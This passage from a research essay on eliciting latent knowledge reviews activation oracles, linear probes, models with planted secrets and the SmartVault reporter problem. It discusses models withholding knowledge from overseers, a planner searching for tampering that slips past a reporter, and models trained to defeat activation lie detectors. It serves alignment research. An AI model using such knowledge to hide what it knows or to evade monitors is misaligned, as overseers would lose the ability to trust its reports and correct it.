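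An oracle might also fail much as the human simulator does, by reconstructing the text the other model was reading and answering as anyone who had read it would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates this by training models to recover the input from activations, though only with models of 8 billion parameters and mainly on question answering. To rule out this shortcut, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. With openly available models, the oracle's accuracy was about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained oracle. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The oracle therefore reads some information that is not in the text, but not much. The low accuracy may be partly due to the models, which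 answered open questions about these people well but yes-or-no questions hardly better than chance.

Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracle often guesses wrong and gives an answer even when it has little information. This is a serious defect in a reporter, because the planner searches for plans that get a reassuring answer, even if that answer is only a guess. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a related weakness, blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what the activations represent from what the oracle can put into words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) moves the reporter inside the model, as a second persona with direct access to the same internal states. This resembles ARC's shared network even more closely, but sharing a network does not determine which rule the reporter learns.

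### Probes that track an opinion

Some probes have learned to track what someone believes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which CCS detected whether a statement agreed with a character described in the prompt rather than whether it was correct.

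Canavan and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a wider range of methods. One was an easy-to-hard probe, which learned from labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The hard task was to tell right from wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They then added a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they instead marked the randomly chosen solution with extra punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and most stayed within 2 points when the mark was a change of tense.

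The failure was more complete on political statements. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. Almost every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness, even when the prompt was about correctness. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many directions from a statistical summary of the activations.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whatever feature is most salient, meaning most prominent in the model's activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports an extreme case in which the "better" of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. The paper's method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

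The easy-to-hard probe did well at detecting malicious sequences of computer commands, a task closer to guarding a vault. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 after training only on comparisons of numbers. No method trained on the commands themselves scored above 0.75 when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the easy-to-hard probe scored only 0.67.

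The character in the mathematics problems was right half the time, whereas a SmartVault labeler is right on every easy case, so the labeler's opinion predicts the training labels far better. If a random opinion can distort what a probe learns, one that is usually right could plausibly distort it more.

### How closely do these tests resemble the vault?

| Study | What holds the truth | Reporter's training cases | Hard cases | Main difference from the vault |
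|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | A model with one planted error | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | Alice is right about hard questions too |
| Roger and colleagues | A model that predicts sensor readings | Programs and stories without tampering | Cases that fool every sensor | No planner searches for tampering |
| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* | A model that checks sums | Lenient evaluators | A strict evaluator | The reward depends on the truth |
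| Karvonen and colleagues | A model with a planted secret | Questions about ordinary text | Questions about the secret | Each secret is one narrow fact |
| Canavan and colleagues | A pretrained model | Comparisons of two numbers | Mathematics, politics, commands | The misleading opinion is random |

Reporters sometimes generalize honestly even when the labels don't require it. The successes with Bob's hard questions and with malicious commands are evidence against the view that reporters trained on easy cases always fail, though they don't contradict the theorem of Friedl and colleagues, which concerns what training may produce. The results on the stories and the political statements are equally strong evidence against expecting honesty by default. Because the labels didn't determine how the reporter would generalize, the result varied with the layer, the wording of the prompts and whatever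 else was prominent in the activations.

Linear probes are also much simpler than the reporter ARC has in mind. A probe takes a weighted sum of signals the network has already computed, so it can't work out what a person would conclude from a video and will imitate a person only if the network represents that person's opinion. ARC's reporter is a network that could learn to simulate people from scratch, or to carry out a translation too complicated for any probe. The probing results are therefore better evidence about whether the truth is easy to read than about which rule a large reporter would learn. Activation oracles are large enough to learn either rule, but researchers have so far tested them on narrow secrets.

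Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find because narrow fine-tuning can leave conspicuous traces in a network. To reduce this effect, the developers of some of the secret-keeping models made 90% of the training data ordinary conversation. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier models with planted secrets are weak tests. It proposes that a better model would withhold only what its overseer could not find, keep withholding it under questioning, and demonstrably still know it.

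The largest difference is that SmartVault has a planner. Bob makes the same mistake every time, and the robbers in the Python vault draw on a fixed list of templates, but a planner would keep trying new kinds of theft until one got past the reporter. Suppose a reporter has an independent 95% chance of catching each new kind of hidden theft. A planner that tries 100 kinds will find at least one that works with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

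*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for reading from a model's activations which answer it recognises as correct, even when it outputs another. The method works on models that have not learned to evade it, but a model trained to hide the signal can defeat it. This is a harsher test than SmartVault, because the vault's planner can change only its actions and not the predictor's network. Roger and colleagues propose a test closer to SmartVault, in which an agent is rewarded for tampering that the detector misses. Their own datasets included no such pressure to evade detection, and they expect their simple techniques to fail seriously in some of the most important cases.

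Reporters may work better with larger models. Mallen and colleagues found that probes closed more of the gap in more capable base models, and the number-comparison probe detected malicious commands much better in the larger of the two models tested. Both results come from models that are small by 2026 standards, on questions whose answers people already know.
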